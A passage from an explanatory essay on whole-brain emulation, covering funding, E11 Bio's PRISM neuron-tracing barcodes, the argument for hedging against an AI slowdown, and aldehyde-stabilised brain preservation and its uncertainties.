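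Money is also scarce. Binder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. He doubts that a billion dollars, 10 to 50 times that amount, would buy a decade or more of progress, because the field would need years to hire and train people and build laboratories. He expects the money to have basically no useful effect if AGI arrives within five years.

A smaller sum may be easier to spend well. Schons thinks that about $100 million could pay for a proper production line for recording and scanning whole brains of insects or young fish. He considers this necessary for a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He also recommends studies of how to infer neural activity from dead tissue, which would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and is surprised that so few people have explored the idea. These studies could show which molecules a human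 scan has to record, making a later project less likely to collect the wrong data.

Mapping brain connections already has a funder. The NIH, the main US government funder of medical research, has made eleven grants for it, including several for scanning mouse brains with electron microscopes. A donor who added money might speed up the mapping, but would make less difference than one who paid for experiments on learning rules. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good overall and knows of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue it.

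### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a temporary nonprofit that hires a full-time team to build one tool or dataset for everyone to use. Companies and university laboratories often have little reason to build such tools and datasets. According to the newsletter *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, these organisations typically start with $50 million to $100 million and have five to seven years to reach set milestones.

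The clearest example in this field is E11 Bio, which developed the protein barcodes for tracing neurons. Todd Huffman and Andrew Payne founded it in 2021. Its supporters include Eric and Wendy Schmidt and several other philanthropists, according to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*. About four years after it was founded, its scientists and their collaborators published their main result in a preprint. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISM, the full method for making and reading the barcodes and using them to trace neurons.

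They used viruses to deliver the 18 barcode proteins to part of a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They expanded tissue slices fivefold, then stained, imaged and washed them seven times to read the barcodes and five synapse markers. Software used the barcodes to separate neighbouring neurons, then to rejoin pieces it had wrongly split.

The eightfold gain in tracing accuracy means that the software could follow a neuron eight times as far before making a mistake as it could with a single fluorescent protein. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, attribute a fourfold gain to separating neurons better and the rest to rejoining them. The barcodes also let the software reconnect neurons across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres.

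This is an advance, but mapping a whole brain is still far away. The volume was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The eightfold gain applies only to neurons that took up the proteins. Park and colleagues did not compare their method with electron microscopy, and their voxels measured 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, too coarse to follow the thinnest axons reliably. Payne and colleagues see "a clear path to connectomics at 100x lower cost", but they would first have to combine barcodes with a stain that shows every cell.

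Other laboratories can already test the method or build on it without spending years recreating it. Addgene's *E11 Bio PRISM Collection* offers the DNA for making the barcodes, and AWS Open Data's *E11bio PRISM* hosts the images.

It is less clear whether the barcodes would still be useful after AGI. Their main benefit today is to reduce proofreading, which AI will probably do by itself. But even very capable AI might be unable to infer which axons connect across a large missing piece of tissue, which matching barcodes could show. The barcodes might also make scans faster, though only for people who received the gene therapy while alive.

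Convergent Research, which sets up these organisations, has put $400 million into a dozen of them, or about $33 million each, according to the same newsletter. Convergent Research (2026) announced in April that it was launching two more with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One, Meridial, will work on mapping connections in living brains. If Meridial takes five to seven years, it will finish between 2031 and 2033, possibly after AI has taken over much of the research.

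### If AI progress stalls

The case for early work is stronger if AGI doesn't arrive soon. Koene (2024) argues in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* that people should prepare for that possibility now. The article is on the website of the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation. Koene starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow more than ten-billion-fold this decade. Ordinary computer chips improved only tenfold to thirtyfold per decade, even when progress was fastest.

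Much of that growth can happen only once. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending after a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion, and they can switch to chips designed for AI only once. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, Aschenbrenner thinks progress could become much slower. Koene infers that AI developers would then need new ideas, which might have to come from the brain. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because it would show how different parts of the brain work together and let researchers test their theories on the wiring of an individual animal.

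Koene wrote that the outcome should be clear within a few years. AI has kept improving quickly since then, which makes an early stall less likely but is little evidence about the 2030s, when Aschenbrenner expected the slowdown.

If AI stalled, most of Binder's reasons for expecting small savings would disappear. People would have to do the research, so a dataset or a trained team could save years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI stalls for several decades, and that an investment would bring emulation forward by a year in that case. The expected saving is 1.2 months, four times Binder's figure of 0.3 months. But the 1.2 months can't go straight into his formula, because if AI stalled there might be no pause for emulation to outrun.

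Koene's argument also depends on wanting AGI. Someone who fears AGI might welcome a stall and not want brain research to end it. The hedge makes more sense for people who want emulation for its own sake, to study diseases or survive death, since they would otherwise have to wait for AI that might not come.

### Preserving brains instead

Preserving the brains of people who want to survive death would make the wait for a scan much less harmful to them, even if emulation arrived no sooner. Preservation can't be put off until AI improves, because nobody in 2040 will be able to preserve the brain of someone who was cremated in 2030.

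The best-tested method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015 and which was used on the prize-winning pig brain. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a strong fixative, through an animal's blood vessels, which locked the brain's proteins in place within minutes. They then slowly added antifreeze and cooled the brain to about −135 °C, which turned it into a glass-like solid without forming ice. The prize judges examined samples from the pig brain and an earlier rabbit brain under electron microscopes and found the synapses and fine fibres well preserved throughout.

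This is good evidence that the method preserves wiring, but nobody has read a memory from a preserved brain. Surgery provides some indirect evidence that memories have a stable physical form. For certain heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients usually wake with their memories intact. So long-term memories don't depend on continuous activity, though they could still depend on molecules that fixation damages.

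Neuroscientists are divided on whether a preserved brain could be emulated. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025), and about 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could in theory be emulated was about 40%.

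Much of that doubt applies equally to uploading. Every scanning method likely to work on a whole human brain starts by fixing the tissue, so if fixation destroys something essential, a person scanned immediately would lose it too. If uploading works, then, the chance that preservation also works is much higher than 40%. The added risk of preservation comes from differences between how brains are preserved today and how they would be prepared for a future scan.

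One difference is the fixative, glutaraldehyde, which preserves fine structure very well but can stop antibodies from reaching or recognising their targets. Expansion microscopy relies on antibodies to identify molecules, so future scientists might have to find another way to label these brains.

Timing could be a bigger problem. The pigs were under anaesthesia when the procedure began, so their blood vessels were still open. After a person's heart stops, the vessels start to get blocked and cells start to break down, so a brain that reaches the laboratory hours later may preserve poorly. The pig results are therefore weak evidence of how well the procedure would work for somebody who dies unexpectedly at home.

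Finally, an organisation has to keep the brain cold. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, the brain would have about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. Halving the annual risk would raise that to 78%, which would help that person more than having uploading arrive ten years sooner.
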